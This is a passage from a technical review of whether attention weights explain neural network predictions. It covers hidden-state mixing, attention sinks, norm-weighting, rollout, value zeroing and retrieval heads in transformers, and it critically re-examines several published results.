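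Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, looked for this problem in trained recurrent networks and transformers. They used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced each hidden state, then computed how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 if a hidden state depends on a single word to 1 if it depends equally on all of them. For recurrent networks, the averages on three datasets ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.68 to 0.91 with sparsemax. For transformers, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.72 with sparsemax. So even a hidden state that receives all the attention usually depends on many words.

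Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity may make attention a worse explanation, but their evidence is weak. They propose that sparsity encourages more mixing, yet influence was slightly more concentrated with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons above. They also report that importance spreads over more input words as attention gets sparser. But they define the sparsity parameter so that larger values make attention sparser, which means the correlations they print, between −0.41 and −0.94, imply the opposite, and either the sign or the conclusion must be wrong.

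They also found that as attention became sparser on IMDb, it agreed less with gradients and leave-one-out. At least part of that drop comes from the measure, a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that adjusts for ties, because sparse attention leaves many words tied at zero. If only 5 words in a 179-word review have nonzero weight, this version of $\tau$ cannot exceed 0.24, even if those are the five most important words and attention ranks them perfectly.

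A more recent paper, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), fine-tunes pretrained language models to use fewer attention connections between tokens while keeping their performance. In a two-digit addition example, the sparse model finds the right sum with far fewer connections than the original. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so removing connections directly limits how much information they mix. But a single remaining connection can still pass on what a token collected from several others in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's limitation.

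### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to make each hidden state represent its own word. A classifier trained only on labels for whole texts has no reason to preserve individual words, so they added a word-level objective to a bidirectional recurrent network. One version, called tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its word:

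$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The other version uses masked language modelling, the task on which BERT was trained. It selects 15 percent of the words, hides most of them, and trains the network to recover each one from the hidden state at its position. As a simpler alternative, Tutek and Šnajder joined the embedding to the hidden state without adding a loss.

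They then shuffled the trained attention weights. The table gives the fall in F1, in points, for networks with additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Embedding joined on | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

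Both word-level objectives made the weights matter more on every dataset, and neither lowered F1 by more than 2.7 points before shuffling. With dot-product attention, tying still helped on every dataset, but masked language modelling did not always help. On IMDb, for example, it reduced the fall after shuffling from 22.9 to 18.5 points.

The largest drops in F1 exaggerate how much information was lost. When Tutek and Šnajder gave every word the same weight, the tied network's F1 on IMDb dropped from 87.1 to about 31. IMDb has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so random guessing would score about 50. The network was probably classifying most reviews as negative because neutral words now diluted the positive evidence. A different decision threshold might have recovered much of the loss.

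A more direct test passes each hidden state through the output layer separately, as if it had received all the attention. In the ordinary network, most words in an example sentence gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, much as in the recurrent column of the "dull" example. Across correctly classified SST sentences, the average probability for a single word was 0.71 in the ordinary network and 0.59 with tying. With tying, neutral words were closer to 0.5, which favours neither class.

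Preserving a word's identity was not enough for this. Tutek and Šnajder also tried adding the embedding to the hidden state. On SST, this raised the information that hidden states shared with their own words from 2.3 in the ordinary network to 5.1, slightly above the 4.9 that tying produced. Yet the average probability for a single word fell only to 0.69, and the other results resembled those for joining the embedding on. Tying works better because it penalises everything in the hidden state that differs from the word's embedding, including evidence from other words.

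The repair also weakens in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the tied network's score on IMDb by 21.3 points instead of 43.3. It lowered the ordinary three-layer network's score by only 1.4 points. Tutek and Šnajder describe these results as preliminary, but they fit the idea that each layer adds more mixing.

### Forcing hidden states apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, started from the similarity between hidden states. They measured it by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

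$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\Big(h_t,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} h_s\Big).$$

A conicity near 1 means that the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, so almost any set of attention weights gives a similar context vector. In ordinary recurrent networks, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 on 14 datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

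Their first design subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones. The second leaves the network unchanged and adds conicity to the training loss, which lowered conicity by 71 to 93 percent. With either design, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than before, and removing items in order of attention flipped decisions sooner on several datasets. In paraphrase detection, decisions still flipped late, which makes sense for a task that requires comparing whole sentences.

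The next table compares the ordinary network with the one trained on the conicity loss. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a network that processes each word separately. The last two columns give the correlation between attention weights and input gradients. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which is less sensitive than Kendall's $\tau$ to the order of unimportant words.

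| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, conicity loss | Accuracy, separate words | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, conicity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDb | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 87.9 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| CNN questions | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

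The correlation rose on every dataset tested except SNLI. On SST and IMDb, the repaired network was about as accurate as one that uses no context, so a developer who wants readable attention there could leave out the encoder. The repair is more useful on Amazon reviews and discharge summaries, where context improves accuracy and the repaired network keeps most of that improvement. On questions about CNN news articles, the repair lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

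Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a second network to extract a short set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction. On SST, attention mass on these words rose from 0.35 to 0.62, even though the extracts got shorter. On Amazon reviews, it rose from 0.35 to 0.40, but the extracts grew from 16 to 24 percent of the text. Lift, which is attention mass divided by the extract's share of the text, therefore fell from 2.1 to 1.7 on Amazon, but it rose on six of the eight classification datasets.

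Low conicity doesn't guarantee that a hidden state represents its own word. If an encoder swapped the hidden states at "plot" and "dull", conicity would stay the same, and so would the results of shuffling and decision-flip tests. The high attention weight would move with the state from "dull", so a heat map would highlight "plot" instead. Only tests that involve the input words, such as deleting them or computing gradients with respect to them, could reveal the error.

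*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) compared tying and the conicity loss on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It measured how well four methods for tracing importance back to input words, including integrated gradients, agreed with one another. Tying improved agreement for both networks on all four datasets. On SST, the average Pearson correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.86 for the recurrent network and from 0.28 to 0.60 for DistilBERT. The conicity loss improved agreement in only five of the eight cases, which fits the objection above. Agreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is faithful. But the test didn't use attention weights, so mixing seems to cause problems for other explanations too.

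### Implications for a tagging loss

SHERLOCK's tagging loss is also a word-level objective, because it trains each hidden state to indicate whether its own word belongs to a relevant date. It should therefore separate the hidden states at relevant dates from those around them and make the relevance score more sensitive to the attention weights. Jukić and colleagues similarly predict that importance methods would agree better on tasks that require information about individual words, such as sequence labelling, but did not test this.

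But a tagging loss constrains hidden states much less than the repairs do. Masked language modelling has to distinguish "plan" from "case", while SHERLOCK's tagger gives both words the same tag, so their hidden states can stay alike. The tagger also needs hidden states to mix in information from nearby words, since the reason to discard "next month" lies in the words around it. The tagging loss therefore rewards the mixing that tying penalises.

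Patra and colleagues could check both effects with their two trained models. If this reasoning is right, zeroing the weights on a relevant date should change the score more in the model with the tagging loss, while rewriting the words around the date should still change the score in both models. The first result would show that attention had become a better guide to the hidden states, but not to the words.

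Kamp and colleagues trained taggers to find the words that people had marked as reasons for a label. They separately measured sufficiency, which is how much confidence a classifier loses when given only those words. They found no relationship between how easy the words were to tag and their sufficiency, so a classifier can't necessarily rely on marked words just because they are easy to tag. The taggers were separate networks, however, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tagger and a classifier share an encoder.

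### Deleting sentences from court cases

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* runs a deletion test on a model that largely avoids the mixing problem. The model predicts which laws apply by using the text of each law as a query over the sentences of the case description. A pretrained network encodes every sentence separately, so each sentence's vector contains information only from that sentence. Deleting a sentence from the text therefore has the same effect as setting its weights to zero and rescaling the rest, which means that Serrano and Smith's test, applied to this model, also measures the effect of removing text from the input.

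Each law has three attention heads, and the explanation for a prediction is the most attended sentence from each head. Two or three heads often give the most weight to the same sentence. The researchers deleted these sentences and counted how often the model stopped predicting the law. They then kept only these sentences and counted how often the model still predicted the law.

| Cases | Average sentences per case | Prediction lost after deletion | Prediction kept with only these sentences |
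|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 laws | 57 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

In the Indian cases, deleting at most three sentences out of about 57 reversed 43 percent of the predictions, which suggests that attention is often high on sentences that the prediction depends on. In the European cases, the selected sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. The researchers suggest that these longer descriptions are repetitive, so other sentences can supply the same evidence.

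They report no comparison with random sentences, and the 90.2 percent is especially hard to judge without one. The model has only ten articles to choose from, and training counted a relevant article three times as much as an irrelevant one, which encourages the model to predict articles freely. Many sentences chosen at random might also be enough. Deleting and keeping the same number of random sentences from each case would show how much of the result is due to attention.

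## Large weights on separators and first tokens in transformers

Mixing makes it hard to tell which words a large attention weight stands for. In transformers, a large weight can also contribute almost nothing to the calculation. In some layers, BERT gives over half of its attention to a separator token, which only marks where a text ends. Many language models do much the same with the first token of their input. Picking out the highest weights in such a model will mostly select these tokens.

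### Separators in BERT

BERT's input begins with a classification token, and a separator token follows each text. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with two separators among about 128 tokens. The separators received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, whereas equal weights would have given them about 1.6 percent.

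Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to a separator is a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction with no effect, and that it happens when a head's usual function doesn't apply. In one head in layer 8, for example, the direct object of a verb attends to the verb, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to a separator. They also considered whether the separators collect a summary of the text for other positions to use. In that case the separators' own attention should range over the whole text, but more than 90 percent of it went to separators.

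As a check, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradients for those weights become very small. Slightly changing the weight on a separator would therefore barely change BERT's output if the other weights stayed the same, but they can't, because any weight the separator loses goes to other tokens.

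### A weight multiplies a vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a heavily weighted token can have so little effect. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

The function $f$ turns a hidden state into its value vector and then maps that vector into the layer's output. Each token contributes its weight times its transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of this product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, which is called norm-weighted attention. Here is an invented example:

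| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length of vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| month | 0.2 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| next | 0.1 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The separator has 3.5 times the weight of "month" but contributes about a third as much.

In BERT, separators with larger attention weights tend to have shorter vectors, so the two tend to cancel. The rank correlation between weight and vector length is −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Short vectors also explain the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is the dot product of the token's transformed vector with another vector, so a short vector tends to give a small derivative.

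For ordinary words the correction is usually smaller. In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths is 22 percent of their mean. But common words tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length. The correlation between rarity and attention weight is only 0.06. BERT therefore gives less influence to words like "the" than a heat map of the weights suggests.

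Norm-weighting treats longer contributions as more important, whatever their direction. If the vector for "next" in the table were (−6, −8), its contribution would cancel that of "month", but the two words would tie for the top score. A long contribution can also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### The first token in language models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the same pattern while trying to save memory when language models process endless text. Their approach was to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens kept, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Perplexity was 5.60 when four line breaks replaced the original first tokens, so there had to be tokens at those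 positions, but their content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues called the first tokens attention sinks because they receive large attention weights. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head must still distribute all its weight when no token is a good match. The first tokens can receive this weight because every later position can attend to them.

The experiment also shows that deletion and replacement can lead to opposite conclusions about a token's importance. In the table above, removing the separator and rescaling the other weights would raise the weight on "month" from 0.2 to 0.67, and its contribution from 1.0 to 3.3. Later layers would then receive much stronger signals than they did in training. A sink can therefore be essential because it keeps weight away from other tokens, even if its own contribution is negligible.

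Researchers usually measure attention sinks by counting the heads that put a large weight on the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head if the first token's weight, averaged over positions, exceeds 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. The share of heads above the threshold, multiplied by the threshold, gives a lower bound on the first token's average weight across all heads.

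| Model | Threshold | Heads above it | Minimum average attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77.0% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92.5% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97.5% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% | 63% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80 percent of the 405B model's attention falls on the first token in a typical prompt. That figure is possible, but their table reports counts of heads, which guarantee only the 63 percent as a minimum.

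### Why sinks form

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters and found that sinks emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and disappeared when the training data were too limited. They then gave every head an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero, so attention to it added nothing to the head's output. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18 percent to zero, while 73 percent of heads now had one on the extra key. The validation loss was almost unchanged.

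They also replaced the softmax with sigmoid weights that didn't have to sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, this lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small models, dividing the sigmoid scores by their sum, as Rei and Søgaard did in their sentence classifier, brought the sinks back. This is good evidence that sinks arise at least partly because the weights have to sum to 1.

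Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because repeated averaging over many layers would otherwise make the hidden states too similar. Sinks slow this mixing by letting heads add very little. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

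They also changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other hidden states when they removed the start marker. This test is weaker than it looks, because removing the marker may break the model. In one of their small models, trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their experiments on training length are more convincing. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many and had similar losses.

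Theory partly supports the idea that sinks are useful. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers need them for tasks in which the right action depends on a trigger, much like the apostrophe in Gemma. But that result is about softmax attention, and Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models worked without sinks.

Researchers still disagree about whether sinks carry information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two rival accounts, one in which the sink is an empty position for idle heads and one in which the model stores information there to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, cites evidence that sinks hold global information that affects the output.

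The first token in an ordinary text generator can't provide that kind of storage. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that this token can't attend to any other, so its hidden state is the same whatever text follows. It can supply a constant but no information about the rest of the prompt. The argument doesn't apply to sinks at later positions or to BERT's separators, which can attend to the whole text.

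### Gated attention

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, an off switch should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at the receiving position, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, $W_g$ is learned during training, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. A gate close to 0 turns the head off at that position. The table shows the average attention on the first token for several kinds of gate in a model with 15 billion parameters.

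| Gate | Attention on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each number in a head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% |
| Same gate for every input | 36.4% |
| Gate never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can turn off one head at one position. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that supplies the information, so it can't turn a head off for one receiving position and leave it on for another. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't turn anything off. This pattern strongly supports the no-op explanation. (Qiu and colleagues write that shared gates and gates on value vectors don't reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a fall of over a third.)

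Earlier work had attributed attention sinks to a few very large activations in the hidden states. The gate on value vectors cut the average of each layer's largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but much of the sink remained, so sinks don't seem to require such large activations.

The best gate also improved the model's predictions slightly. When Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens, a gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 31.7 without the gate. Models can therefore process long texts without sinks, at least if a head has another way to turn itself off.

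But gates don't make the weights easier to read as explanations. The average gate value was 0.116, so a large weight on "month" may still have almost no effect. Removing the sink may even make heat maps more misleading, because an idle head's weights now have to fall on other tokens, where they could look meaningful. Norm-weighted attention on such a model needs to include the gate in the product.

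### Rollout and value zeroing

Norm-weighting corrects the weights within one layer, but the tokens in that layer already contain information from other words. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to follow the weights back to the input. A transformer adds the output of each attention step to the vector already at that position, a shortcut called a residual connection. Rollout assumes that the two parts matter equally. With $W^{(\ell)}$ as the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ as the identity matrix, it computes

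$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}.$$

The product sums the contributions of all paths from an input token to a final position. If the final position gives "month" a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and "month" gives "next" a weight of 0.5 in the first, this path adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the score of "next".

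Rollout's assumption of equal parts is wrong for BERT and similar models. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that the share coming from other tokens was well below one half. Rollout also ignores vector lengths, so it treats a large weight on a separator as a large transfer of information. *GlobEnc* (2022) addresses both problems by combining rollout with vector norms and the other parts of the attention block. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the original method but interprets the result only as a description of how attention spreads, not of how hidden states change.

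Sinks make rollout nearly useless in text generators. Suppose every position after the first puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token in every layer. After the residual correction, 0.6 of the total stays outside the first token at each layer. The first token attends only to itself, so the weight it receives never returns to other words. After 12 layers, all the other words share $0.6^{12}$, or 0.2 percent, of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias towards initial tokens in such models and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted rollout on a generative model with a reading comprehension dataset. The adapted rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that perturbs the attention scores.

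Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), intervenes in the network instead. To measure how much position $i$ uses token $j$, it sets $j$'s value vector to zero in every head of one layer and leaves all the attention weights as they are. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network that follows attention, and compares the new output $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ with the original $\tilde x_i$:

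$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde x_i).$$

A sink whose value vector is already zero gets a score of 0, however large its weight. The test leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it measures what a token contributes but not how its weight limits what other tokens contribute. It also treats a larger change in angle as more important. Because it covers only one layer at a time, tracing its scores back to the input words still requires rollout.

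*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) then rescales the scores for each text to sum to 1. This can undo part of the benefit, because a position that uses almost nothing from its context can look the same as one that depends heavily on it.

### How the corrections compare with deletion

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a DistilBERT model trained for sentiment, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and rollout correlated only slightly better than raw weights (0.13 against 0.09).

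The paper on value zeroing ran a similar deletion test on BERT. The model had to choose between forms such as "do" and "does" for a masked word. Every method in this table used rollout to combine scores across layers.

| Scores combined by rollout | BERT as pretrained | BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-weighted, with residuals and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
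| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Value zeroing does best, and simple norm-weighting does better than the raw weights. But including the residual connection and normalisation in the norms makes the scores worse than random, so accounting for more of the layer doesn't necessarily make the scores more faithful.

Rollout of raw weights scores 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's network but about zero here, although both tasks concern grammatical agreement. BERT's special tokens are a likely reason for the difference. In the paper's worked example, the attention-based scores highlight the classification token, which plays no part in the task, but the deletion test picks out "pictures", the subject of the sentence. Removing it lowers the probability of "were" by 0.99.

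Even 0.31 is a weak correlation, though noise from unimportant words may lower it, as in Jain and Wallace's test. The same paper checked how much of each score fell on the one word that grammatically determines the right answer. Raw attention did worse than random scores, and value zeroing did best across the layers. This test assumes that BERT relies on that word, which is plausible given its 96 to 99 percent accuracy.

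Evidence from translation also supports norm-weighting. Kobayashi and colleagues matched German words with their English counterparts by taking the highest score in the best layer. The error rate was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with norm-weighted attention. However, people chose the word pairs that counted as correct, so this is evidence only of plausibility.

### Measuring localisation when there is a sink

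A measure based on the highest weights can fail completely when one token is a sink, as the k-means overlap score did in the earlier example with a dominant full stop. A sink can also distort averages. When Dangal and Shakya measured how attention declines with distance, Llama-3.2-1B appeared to give tokens 100 places back 3.7 times as much attention as tokens 5 places back. This was because the longer distance happened to reach the start of the text, and they excluded it.

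The simplest remedy is to leave out the sink and compare the remaining weights, as Clark and colleagues did to find the word each head attends to most. Rescaling those weights to sum to 1 is riskier, as an example with two invented heads shows. In both heads, every word's transformed vector has length 5, and the sink's has length 0.5.

| | Active head | Idle head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.20 | 0.99 |
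| Weight on "next month" | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| Weight on all other words | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| Share on "next month", sink excluded and weights rescaled | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share on "next month", norm-weighted | 0.68 | 0.06 |

After rescaling, the idle head looks just as focused on "next month" as the active one, though it draws almost no information from the words. Norm-weighting distinguishes the two heads. A researcher who has only the weights can average the heads before rescaling, so that idle heads contribute little to the result.

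*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds, the sink moves and often falls on mask tokens or white space. Its vector still has the smallest norm (length), so the norm is a better guide to finding the sink than position.

A sink can even inflate a localisation score. Barbero and colleagues found that in models trained without a start marker, the sink falls on whatever token comes first. If an email to such a model opened with "Next month, I plan on taking up Mr Baskerville's case", the word "Next" would receive a lot of attention just for being first. Putting another sentence before it would show how much of that attention was due to "Next" being part of the date.

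## Attention heads that point to the entity or passage a word refers to

Averaging over heads can hide a single specialised head. Researchers have found heads whose largest weight regularly falls on the name a pronoun refers to, or on the sentence that answers a question. Switching off the heads that find answers in long texts makes language models start to invent answers, so in this case a localisation score identifies something the output depends on. But extra attention to a passage doesn't always change the output, and some models attend more to a passage when they get the answer wrong.

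### A coreference head in BERT

Cheng and Erk trained a head to connect mentions of the same person. Clark and colleagues found that BERT acquires such a head without being trained for it. They used texts in which annotators had linked all mentions of the same person or thing. For each mention that refers back to an earlier one (its antecedent), they looked up which other word received the most attention from the mention's main word, ignoring separators and the classification token. They counted the head as correct if that word was the main word of an antecedent.

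The best of BERT's 144 heads, in layer 5, was correct 65 percent of the time. The table compares it with three simple methods.

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Hand-written rules | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| BERT's best head | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

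The head does more than match repeated words, since its advantage over that method is 6 points for names but 17 or 18 points for pronouns and other noun phrases, where the two mentions often use different words.

However, the head can be scored correct without giving the right word a large weight. If a separator gets 0.90 of the attention and the right name gets 0.05, the name still counts as the most attended word. The test also covers only words that have an antecedent, so it doesn't show where the head attends for other words. Because Clark and colleagues didn't switch the head off, we don't know whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

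### Entity tracking from averaged attention

Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, look for entity tracking in a model's attention weights, averaged over all heads in the last layer. They treat every noun phrase of up to four words as an entity and measure how much of the attention between different tokens connects two entity tokens, an entity token and a non-entity token, or two non-entity tokens.

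In five small language models reading sentences from film reviews, more than 70 percent of this attention involved at least one entity token. The study takes this as evidence that entities anchor the models' attention, but the figure needs to be compared with chance. In the study's worked example, 6 of 11 tokens belong to noun phrases, so 45 of the 55 possible pairs, or 82 percent, involve an entity token. Equal attention to every pair would therefore give a figure as high as the one observed.

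They also fine-tuned the models to grade the sentiment of the reviews. They report that attention between entity tokens increased in all five models, but their table shows that it fell in four. In the smallest Llama model, accuracy doubled from 0.26 to 0.52 even though the share of attention between entity tokens fell by 0.94 percentage points and the share between other tokens rose by 3.22.

The measure also doesn't show whether two noun phrases refer to the same thing, so it doesn't really test entity tracking. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how fine-tuning affects the internal mechanism for entity tracking. Jeon and Strube consider such analyses too demanding for routine use, so they wanted a simpler measure.

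### The retrieval score

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* to find heads that copy from the needle. In one test, the needle was a tip to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

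Each time the model generates a token, they check where a head's largest attention weight falls. The head has copied the token if that weight falls inside the needle, on the same token that the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}.$$

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes this score as the overlap between the tokens a head retrieves and the needle. The score resembles the overlap score for SHERLOCK, but measures recall rather than precision and also requires the attended token to match the output. The invented example below shortens the needle to six tokens.

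| Generated token | Token with the largest weight | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
| a | first token of the text | no |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | yes |

The retrieval score is 4/6, or 0.67, although the largest weight falls inside the needle in five of the six steps. A head that always attended one word behind the output would have its largest weight inside the needle at nearly every step and still score 0. The score also depends only on which token has the largest weight, so a step with 0.50 on the first token and 0.45 on the right word adds nothing to it.

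Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1. This threshold is well above chance, since a head that attended to a random position in a text of 1,000 tokens would attend to the right one only about once in a thousand steps.

Few heads pass the threshold. In the version published in 2025, Wu and colleagues report that 3 to 6 percent of heads score above 0.1, only 0.1 to 0.8 percent above 0.5, and 45 to 73 percent never copy from the needle. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model adapted to long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

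The same heads do the copying after fine-tuning. Their scores in the original models and the fine-tuned versions have correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. Correlations between model families are close to zero, as expected, because head numbers don't correspond across models trained separately.

### What happens without retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model needs these heads by masking them, which removes their contribution. The long-text version of Llama 2 scored 63.6 percent on the needle test with the 20 highest-scoring heads masked, compared with 94.7 percent with 20 random heads masked. When they masked more than 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 percent.

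Masking more heads also changed the errors. At first the model left out part of the needle, such as the sandwich or the park, and later it invented answers, such as going to the beach. Even without masking, the model sometimes answered from the wrong part of the text, and when it did, the retrieval heads were attending to that part. When the model invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

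The next table shows results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on other tasks. The score is F1 for questions about recent news articles and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | No heads masked | 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 55.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| Maths problems, with written reasoning | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| Exam questions, with written reasoning | 43.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
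| Exam questions, answer only | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The news questions give the clearest result, because masking random heads does almost no harm there. When the model writes out its reasoning on maths problems, masking random heads removes more than half of its accuracy, and masking retrieval heads removes nearly all of it. In one problem, about a man who runs three sprints three times a week, the masked model replaced these numbers with made-up ones.

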